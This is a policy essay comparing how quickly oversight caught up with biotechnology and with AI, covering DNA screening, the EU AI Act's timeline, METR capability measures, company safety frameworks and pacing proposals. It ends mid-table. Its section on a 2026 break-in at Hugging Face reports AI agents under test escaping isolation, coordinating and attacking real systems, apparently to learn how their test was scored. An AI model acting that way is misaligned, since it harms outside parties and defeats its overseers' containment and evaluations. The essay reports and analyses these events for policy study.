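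*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report on new US rules for synthetic DNA, reports the reactions of three American scientists. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks the change from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt, who proposed CRISPR gene drives, welcomes the rules but finds some of their key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only within the United States, leave out the many benchtop machines already in use, and do nothing about other ways to alter DNA.

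Foreign suppliers may feel more pressure to screen than Gronvall expects. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that screening could spread abroad without a treaty because suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large companies, but much less so for a small one with no American sales.

There is a bigger gap at home because the policy, as NTI notes, does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them therefore has little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills in both chambers, but neither has become law. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad,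 Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that many do not yet do so.

Two of the three conditions for blaming delay clearly hold here. Companies had been screening orders for years, so a rule was feasible, and the official guidance was out of date. The third condition, harm, is missing, but that is weak reassurance because such attacks would be rare and hard to trace. The better argument for acting sooner is that the rule was cheap, and the companies that would bear most of the cost were asking for it.

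### What caution has cost

Rules that come too early or cover too much can also do harm, but their victims are harder to identify than those of a pandemic. For example, nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had reached the market sooner.

LeRoy Walters estimates that recombinant DNA research lost two or three years at most. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he defends much of that delay. He argues that scientists in 1973 and 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the danger, and that other laboratory hazards, such as infectious microbes and cancer-causing viruses, were well known. He contrasts the scientists' public warnings with later false reassurances about donated blood in the early years of AIDS and about beef during the mad cow outbreak. His figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and he had reason to think well of the Recombinant DNA Advisory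 Committee (RAC) because he served on it.

Oversight also took officials' attention away from other work. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, while also running all of NIH.

A two-year delay could have harmed patients by holding up safer treatments. Until 1985, doctors treated children who grew too slowly with a hormone taken from dead bodies. Some batches transmitted Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and more than 100 people in France died after treatment in the early to mid-1980s. American regulators approved a version made with recombinant DNA, which carries no such risk, in October 1985. If the guidelines delayed that drug by two years, some of these patients may have died because of the delay, though nobody has shown this. Genentech had bacteria making the hormone by 1979, and much of the remaining time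 went on testing and manufacture, which the guidelines affected less. A full account of the harm from caution would have to look for losses of this kind, but Walters's estimate covers only the length of the delay.

The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding gives a rough measure of how often a hurried restriction stops the wrong work. When the pause ended in December 2017, the New York Times reported that NIH had stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop infected mice for testing drugs and vaccines. The disease had appeared in people two years earlier and was still killing them. Nearly half the projects resumed before anyone had finished the risk assessment that the pause was meant to allow. Officials granted the first exemptions within about two months, so most of the delay fell on the other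 eleven projects, which could wait up to 38 months. Some of those may have been dangerous enough to justify the wait, but the government never published an assessment of each project, so outsiders can't tell how many.

Bad rules can also do physical harm. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) cites a California rule on furniture flammability that became in effect a national standard because manufacturers found it simplest to follow it everywhere. The rule filled American homes with flame retardants that may be toxic.

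### The case for waiting

Such mistakes are the basis of a serious argument that regulators should often wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, borrows the argument from finance. A company that can build a factory but doesn't have to holds what economists call a real option, which is valuable because the company can wait to see whether demand appears. Regulators hold a real option too, because they can wait before making a rule. A rule made today uses up the chance to make a better one next year, so its benefits have to exceed the value of that chance as well as its direct costs.

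A small model shows when the argument works. Suppose that a technology has a probability *p* of being dangerous. A rule would cost *C* in lost benefits over its lifetime, and it is too hard to repeal once in force. If regulators wait a year they will learn the truth, but a dangerous technology will do harm *h* in the meantime. Regulating now costs *C* in every case. Waiting costs *h* + *C* if the technology is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, which averages *p*(*h* + *C*). Waiting is therefore better when

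*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected harm during the wait, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless rule. If *p* is one in five and *C* is $100 million, regulators should wait unless a dangerous technology would do more than $400 million of harm in that year.

The threshold for acting is lower if the rule is easy to lift. Suppose a temporary version costs $10 million for the year and lapses if the technology proves safe. Regulators should then act at once if a dangerous technology would do more than $50 million of harm in the year, an eighth of the previous figure. Scientists agreed to roughly this arrangement at Asilomar, although NIH then had no procedure for relaxing the interim rules.

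Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further than Rinehart. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that legislators should rarely write laws for a particular technology. He describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press through elevators to AI, in which people marvel at an invention, grow afraid of it and then legislate. He argues that the resulting laws raise costs and often suit the largest companies, which have the most influence over drafting. They are also hard to repeal when the technology changes. In his view, general law already covers most of what people fear. Fraud law applies to fraud committed with new software, and courts can apply old rules on defective products to driverless cars.

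His deeper objection, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that lawmakers need facts no central body can collect, such as how much risk each person would accept in exchange for convenience. He notes that researchers have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he sees little hope that a legislature can judge a tool that is a few years old. "Error becomes law," he writes, once the legislature turns its guess into a statute.

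Dickinson and Rinehart reach similar conclusions from premises that do not fit together well. Rinehart values waiting because information will arrive, but if Dickinson is right that lawmakers can never obtain much of the information they need, waiting will not supply it. Dickinson answers that courts can learn case by case. Dickinson and Frazier add that lawsuits bring out facts about failures nobody could have predicted. They concede that courts are imperfect and slow, and that genuinely new and systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

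The history of recombinant DNA gives this side some support. NIH kept its rules tied to one technique long after the technique had proved a poor indicator of danger, much as Dickinson predicts. But the rules imposed little burden by his standards, and NIH could loosen them quickly once it had an amendment procedure, because Congress had never put them into a statute.

Lawsuits would have been a poor substitute for oversight in most of the cases in this section. They work best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and the defendant can pay for it, as with defamation or a faulty car, two of Dickinson's main examples. Anyone suing over the 1977 pandemic would have had no hope of proving where the virus came from. Gelsinger's family sued the university and settled in 2000, but the hundreds of unreported events in other trials came to light because NIH requested records.

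The model assumes that a rule made next year will still end the harm. Waiting stops being sensible when that assumption fails, as it does for a virus that has begun to spread or a gene drive designed to cross a continent. In those cases *h* includes everything that follows the release, and no later rule can undo it. Rinehart suggests that detection matters more than prevention for the most extreme risks, but that is true only if somebody can act on a warning before the damage is done. There may be little time to do so, since COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks of its discovery.

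Waiting is also justified only if regulators learn something from it. If nobody studies the technology during the year, they finish it with the same *p* and the same decision, having risked the harm for nothing. NIH used its time fairly well in the late 1970s, when it gathered evidence on *E. coli*. But in the years after the mousepox paper, American officials did not compile the record of laboratory mistakes that Gryphon Scientific would later need for its risk assessment.

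## How far does AI oversight trail AI capability?

Several groups publish figures for how many times more capable AI became in a given year, a measurement nobody can make for gene drives. These figures can go into the growth formula, although they are less reliable than they look.

### Three measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Older kinds of model improved by about 6 points a year.

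In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, about five months ahead of Epoch's trend line. The line, fitted to data from before September, gives 168 for the week of the record, with a likely range of 164 to 174. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead has passed from one laboratory to another. A rule that bound only the current leader would therefore soon miss the best model.

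The index is good for spotting a change of pace, but it has no natural zero, so nobody can turn 14 points into a percentage or a doubling time. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. The average also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

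In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later.

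The price determines how long a dangerous ability stays with the few organisations that can afford it. A law that covers only the largest developers may be adequate when the ability first appears but miss many of its users two years later. However, the figures cover the cost of running a model, not of building one. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

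The doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model spends on it (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, compared with 165 days on an older set of tasks.

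Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it uses. Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

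In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

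AI may be progressing even more slowly on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which means METR's doubling time overstates how fast useful ability is growing. If the gap were constant at 33-fold, real work would trail the tests by about five doublings, or 22 months, but the doubling time would be the same. Slower progress on everyday work is less reassuring for a regulator worried about hacking than for an employer, because software can check whether an attack has worked, and AI improves fastest at tasks that software can check.

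### The EU's 44 months

Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act only after the European Commission had proposed it.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament proposes duties for the models behind such products | 6 |
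| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 6 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 8 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 12 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 12 |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed duties for high-risk uses are due | 16 |

Enforceable rules under the EU AI Act came 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Recognition took about six months and the decision another 14. The remaining 24 months, more than half the total, came after the Act became law. Government negotiators had started discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, so the subject was not new when Parliament took it up in 2023.

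The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators agreed on a new date of December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

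With a lag of 44 months and METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the growth formula gives

2^(44/4.3) ≈ 1,200

By this measure, the software tasks that the best models can complete became about 1,200 times longer between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth until duties began (32 months) | Growth until enforcement (44 months) |
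|---|---|---|
| 131 days, METR's figure since 2023 | 175 times | 1,200 times |
| 165 days, from METR's older tasks | 60 times | 280 times |
| 7 months, METR's first estimate for 2019 to early 2025 | 24 times | 79 times |

An error of only 10 per cent in the 131-day doubling time would roughly halve or double the factor of 1,200. Even so, every figure in the table far exceeds the single doubling that the rough standard allows. To meet that standard at METR's current rate, the EU would have needed enforceable rules within a little over four months.

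The factor of 1,200 exaggerates how outdated the Act is. It measures how much changed while nobody could enforce anything. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, and those duties do not depend on what models could do in 2022. One number in the Act will become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer, much as the drone makers in the invented example got under the weight limit. The Commission can change this threshold without reopening the whole Act.

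China was much faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, or about two doublings on METR's figure. The rules mainly cover services offered to the public and the content those services may produce. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A government can act this quickly when one agency can issue binding rules, but these rules left the development of dangerous abilities largely unregulated.

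### American states, Congress and a forecast

The first American laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models came from states. A California senator introduced a bill on the safety of these models in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a milder bill exactly a year later. That law took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release and three months after he signed it. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each company decides most of what its framework contains. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which applies from January 2027.

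Congress has passed nothing comparable. The news outlet Transformer reported on 4 December 2026 that members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time.

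Even if Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, which is very unlikely, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. This is much earlier than its previous forecasts, in which even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

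METR's results on judgement are a reason to doubt the new date, since choosing a promising line of research is the kind of task that models do badly. But forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, against five for the previous leader, and she thought her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The estimate for the new model was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

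If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, most of the SAFE AI Act would need to be in effect before the end of 2027. Because most of it takes effect 18 months after passage, Congress would have had to pass it by June 2026. That delay is much easier to defend if the forecast is two or three years too early.

### Institutes whose mandates changed

Britain and the United States built expertise faster than they wrote laws. Both announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They could move quickly because the institutes did not need a statute. Without one, neither institute started with a legal power to demand access to a model, so both depended on companies' cooperation.

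Britain and the United States both changed the mandates of their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, put more emphasis on crime and national security, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the American institute's work in January. In June, the Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

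Both bodies kept testing models, and their narrower remits still include many of the most serious dangers. But the American government redirected its institute without a vote in Congress, about 19 months after the previous administration founded it. It treated the 2024 gain-of-function policy in much the same way.

### How often companies rewrite their own rules

The main AI companies have their own safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. A company names a level of ability in advance, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and states the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it.

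| Company | First version | Revisions by the end of 2025 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | 8 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026, and another version took effect that July. No legislature revises its rules this often. Even so, AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, roughly triples in seven months.

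Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added risks to the list its framework covers. In 2025 it added models that might deceive or resist the people in charge of them, and models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's revision made its criteria for tracking a risk more explicit, but it also dropped persuasion from the risks the company tracks and allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

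Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company dropped that unilateral commitment in the February 2026 version, arguing that if one careful company stopped alone, it would leave the field to less careful ones. The new version added regular public reports on risk and some outside review. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one laboratory might achieve little, but a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes expensive gives the public weak protection.

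### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

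Other companies soon reported similar events. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own.

Official responses took longer. The Next Web reported in mid-October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. About five months after the break-in, no legislature appears to have changed a law because of it.

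The Commission may lack the authority it needs. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real computers. But the Act describes such testing as deliberate, and these tests were meant to stay inside an artificial environment. The Commission can also cite the duty to manage the risks of the most capable models throughout their life, which it interprets as beginning during training. The lawyers' argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one already on sale. Timing could also matter, because in July the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

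California's own frontier law has a similar gap. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not count. The lawsuit has a known defendant and a company with the money to pay, both of which claims over the 1977 flu pandemic would have lacked. Gregory Dickinson, who thinks general law can deal with most new technology, would presumably see the case as a fair test of his view, though a court may take years to decide it.

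The NIH guidelines of 1976 applied to research years before anyone sold a product, whereas the AI Act is mostly modeled on product safety law and applies once a company puts a product on the market. A model can do damage before then, as happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to isolate their tests, so a rule requiring effective isolation was feasible. By the criterion applied earlier to laboratory accidents, the break-in should be blamed on delay if the Act turns out not to cover such tests, and on enforcement if it does.

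### Is recognition now quick and decision slow?

Measured in months, AI oversight has kept up with the quickest of the biological cases:

| Case and starting date | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from the 1973 demonstration | 3 | 36 | Almost none | 39 |
| Gain-of-function research, from the 2001 mousepox paper | 37 | 96 | Almost none | 133 |
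| General-purpose AI in the EU, from ChatGPT | 6 | 14 | 24 | 44 |
| Frontier AI in California, from ChatGPT | 14 | 20 | 3 | 37 |

Gene drives do not fit the table, because the warning came before the capability. The AI rows are also debatable. Researchers were warning about advanced AI long before 2022, and counting from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, would add 30 months to both rows.

Deciding what to do took longer than any other stage in California, and Washington has still not decided. In the EU, the longest stage was implementation, which took almost no time in the biological cases. No public funder pays for most frontier AI, so governments cannot rely on grant conditions as NIH did. They have to bind private companies by law, and lawmakers usually give companies time to prepare. California kept that time to three months, partly by requiring little more than the large laboratories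 already did.

Recognition is now quick for public events. ChatGPT was impossible to miss, and METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in appeared within weeks. Abilities that develop inside a company can take longer to recognize. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model and skips some models, and the best ones are becoming too capable for its tests to measure.

A dispute at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to recognize that AI has reached a threshold, even with unusual access. The company's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this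 threshold.

METR had spent months investigating the same question inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the two documents together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She may be right, since METR's central estimate falls on the threshold, but the range extends well to either side, so the evidence is inconclusive. A threshold is a poor trigger for safeguards if experts with months of access cannot tell whether a company has crossed it.

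Outsiders have access to even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But a legislator in November 2026 could not have checked those conclusions from the published report.

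## Which mechanisms could shorten the lag for AI?

The EU took 44 months to get enforceable rules for general-purpose AI, about ten times METR's doubling time. No single reform is likely to close that gap, because the delay built up over several stages and each mechanism shortens only some of them. Governments can also narrow the gap by slowing the technology.

### Reviews fixed in advance

Under planned adaptation, a rule states when and how officials will review it and change it as evidence arrives. This shortens the revision lag because nobody has to win a political argument just to reopen the subject. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules and found five programmes that both revise rules when relevant knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge. The practice is rare, according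 to their summary in IRGC's *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), but American agencies use it for air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety.

Officials need new evidence to discuss at a review, and the duty to produce it is easy to forget. The Asilomar organisers proposed annual reassessments in 1975, but NIH did not adopt a formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979.

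The EU's AI Act requires regular reviews of its rules. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, but its first full evaluation of the Act is not due until August 2029, and then every four years. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow more than 2,000-fold in the four years between evaluations.

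Agencies also miss their review dates. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its main pollution limits every five years. The agency set new limits for airborne particles in 1987 and did not finish the next revision until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court imposed a deadline. The five-year rule did give outsiders grounds to sue, but lawsuits are far too slow for a technology that doubles in months, so a review date for AI rules needs a consequence that takes effect without a court.

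### Thresholds agreed before a model reaches them

A capability threshold shortens the decision lag because people argue about the safeguards before the model that needs them exists. The Asilomar scheme similarly matched levels of containment to estimated risk. AI companies have written thresholds into their safety frameworks, and a law could also set them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes mandatory outside testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model it judged unacceptably risky. Using both a computation threshold and tests makes sense because a developer knows before training how much computation it will use, while tests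 are a better guide to ability but can't be run until there is a model to test.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to rules that require a company to persuade auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares them to planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never deployed. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure may approve weak arguments. Companies might also stop running models on tasks where they could misbehave, which would leave everyone less informed.

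These are good objections to a threshold that matters only at release, but they are weaker against one that applies from the start of training and requires precautions an inspector can check. An inspector can tell whether a computer is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model will ever misuse that connection. But somebody still has to decide which level a model has reached, and METR's months inside Anthropic did not settle that question.

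### Leaving the details to codes and standards

A legislature can set a general duty and let another body write the technical details. This shortens the decision lag, and also the revision lag if that body can amend its text easily. NIH could change its recombinant DNA guidelines about every three months because Congress had never put them into a statute.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main example for AI. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, took comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups, and published it on 10 July 2025. This took a little over nine months, compared with 39 months for the AI Act itself to go from proposal to entry into force. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it is meeting its legal duties. Companies that refuse must show this another way. Most of the leading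 Western developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The experts missed their May deadline by ten weeks but finished three weeks before the duties began. They had a reason to stop arguing, because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no code was ready by then.

The standards for high-risk uses of AI had no such effective backstop. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, which became one of the reasons for postponing the duties to December 2027. Delegating the work had moved the delay from parliament to technical committees. Companies that disliked the duties benefited from the delay, so they had little reason to hurry the committees.

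Delegated rules can also be too loose. The code lets each company that signs it set its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same text and take quite different precautions.

### Soft law that somebody enforces

Soft law can appear within weeks or months, which makes it the quickest way to shorten the decision lag. Gene drive researchers, for example, agreed on laboratory safeguards in four months. Marchant argued in a 2021 article for Carnegie Council that waiting for legislation would be irresponsible. About 15 years earlier, he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote the article.

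Two features made the AI programmes in his database more effective: people saw them as legitimate, and somebody could enforce them indirectly. His best example is from biology, where leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show they followed agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. AI companies don't depend on journals in that way, but they do need insurance, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores accepted guidelines. Courts can also hold a company liable for harm it caused by departing from an established industry principle.

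Liability will be weaker if a company can escape it just by complying with a statute. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei opposes such a shield. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees but adds that liability alone is not enough.

Marchant concedes that soft law works less well when following it would reduce a company's profits. The voluntary accord that the main AI laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 will test this. They signed it 17 days after Amodei publicly called for slower development, sooner than any law could have been passed. But eleven weeks after his call, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

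### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents shortens the recognition lag if people obey it, which gene therapy researchers in the 1990s mostly failed to do. Amodei wants AI companies to report safety incidents "promptly", which each company could interpret differently. The EU's code is more exact, requiring companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

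A deadline makes a late report obvious but doesn't reveal an incident that a company keeps to itself. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing the information. A similar channel for employees of AI companies would probably work better for accidents than for deliberate concealment by managers, who could identify the few people who knew about it.

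### Expertise inside the regulator

An agency with its own experts can recognise a problem early and does not have to learn the subject before revising a rule. NIH's advisory committee, for example, wrote its framework for gene therapy five years before the first authorised trial.

*Regulatory Capacity*, a George Washington University study published in September 2026, compares the American regulators of gene therapy with those of connected and automated vehicles. It uses a concept from business research, absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to take in and apply outside knowledge. Companies build this ability to stay competitive, but the study found that public agencies also treat it as a public good. They spend their own resources helping outsiders understand and use new knowledge, which the researchers call "convening" and "seeding". This suggests that an AI regulator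 need not hire every expert it relies on, which matters when companies can pay experts far more than a government can.

The Food and Drug Administration already had to clear experimental drugs before doctors could try them on patients, so it was the obvious regulator for gene therapies. Automated cars had no single obvious regulator, because one federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles while the states license drivers, and a car that drives itself falls under both arrangements. AI is more like automated cars. The same model may give medical advice, trade shares and find weaknesses in software, so a regulator of any one of these uses will see only part of what the model can do.

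British and American AI institutes bring the expertise together, but they began without legal powers over developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to this, and Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. Banking also shows how the idea can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had recognised many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

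### Proposals to slow AI down

In the growth formula, a longer doubling time *d* helps as much as a shorter lag *L*. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI supported the request and predicted that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

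Preparing the tools early is sensible, as is setting a threshold early, because an emergency is a bad time to design either. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. He distinguished pacing, which means choosing how fast to go, from a pause, which stops progress altogether.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a broader effort to pace the frontier. The speed limit would start as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day version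 on its own models.

### What would the wait gain?

Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to change a rule. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about sevenfold in those months. Progress would have to slow to about 36 per cent of its present speed for that length to only double.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it much less than that. Several researchers have estimated the effect:

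| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Share of a 12-month rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 4% |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 10% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | 17% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 29–42% |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 35% |
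| 15% cap on computing power for research that makes AI more capable | Runaway self-improvement | 12 months | 100% |

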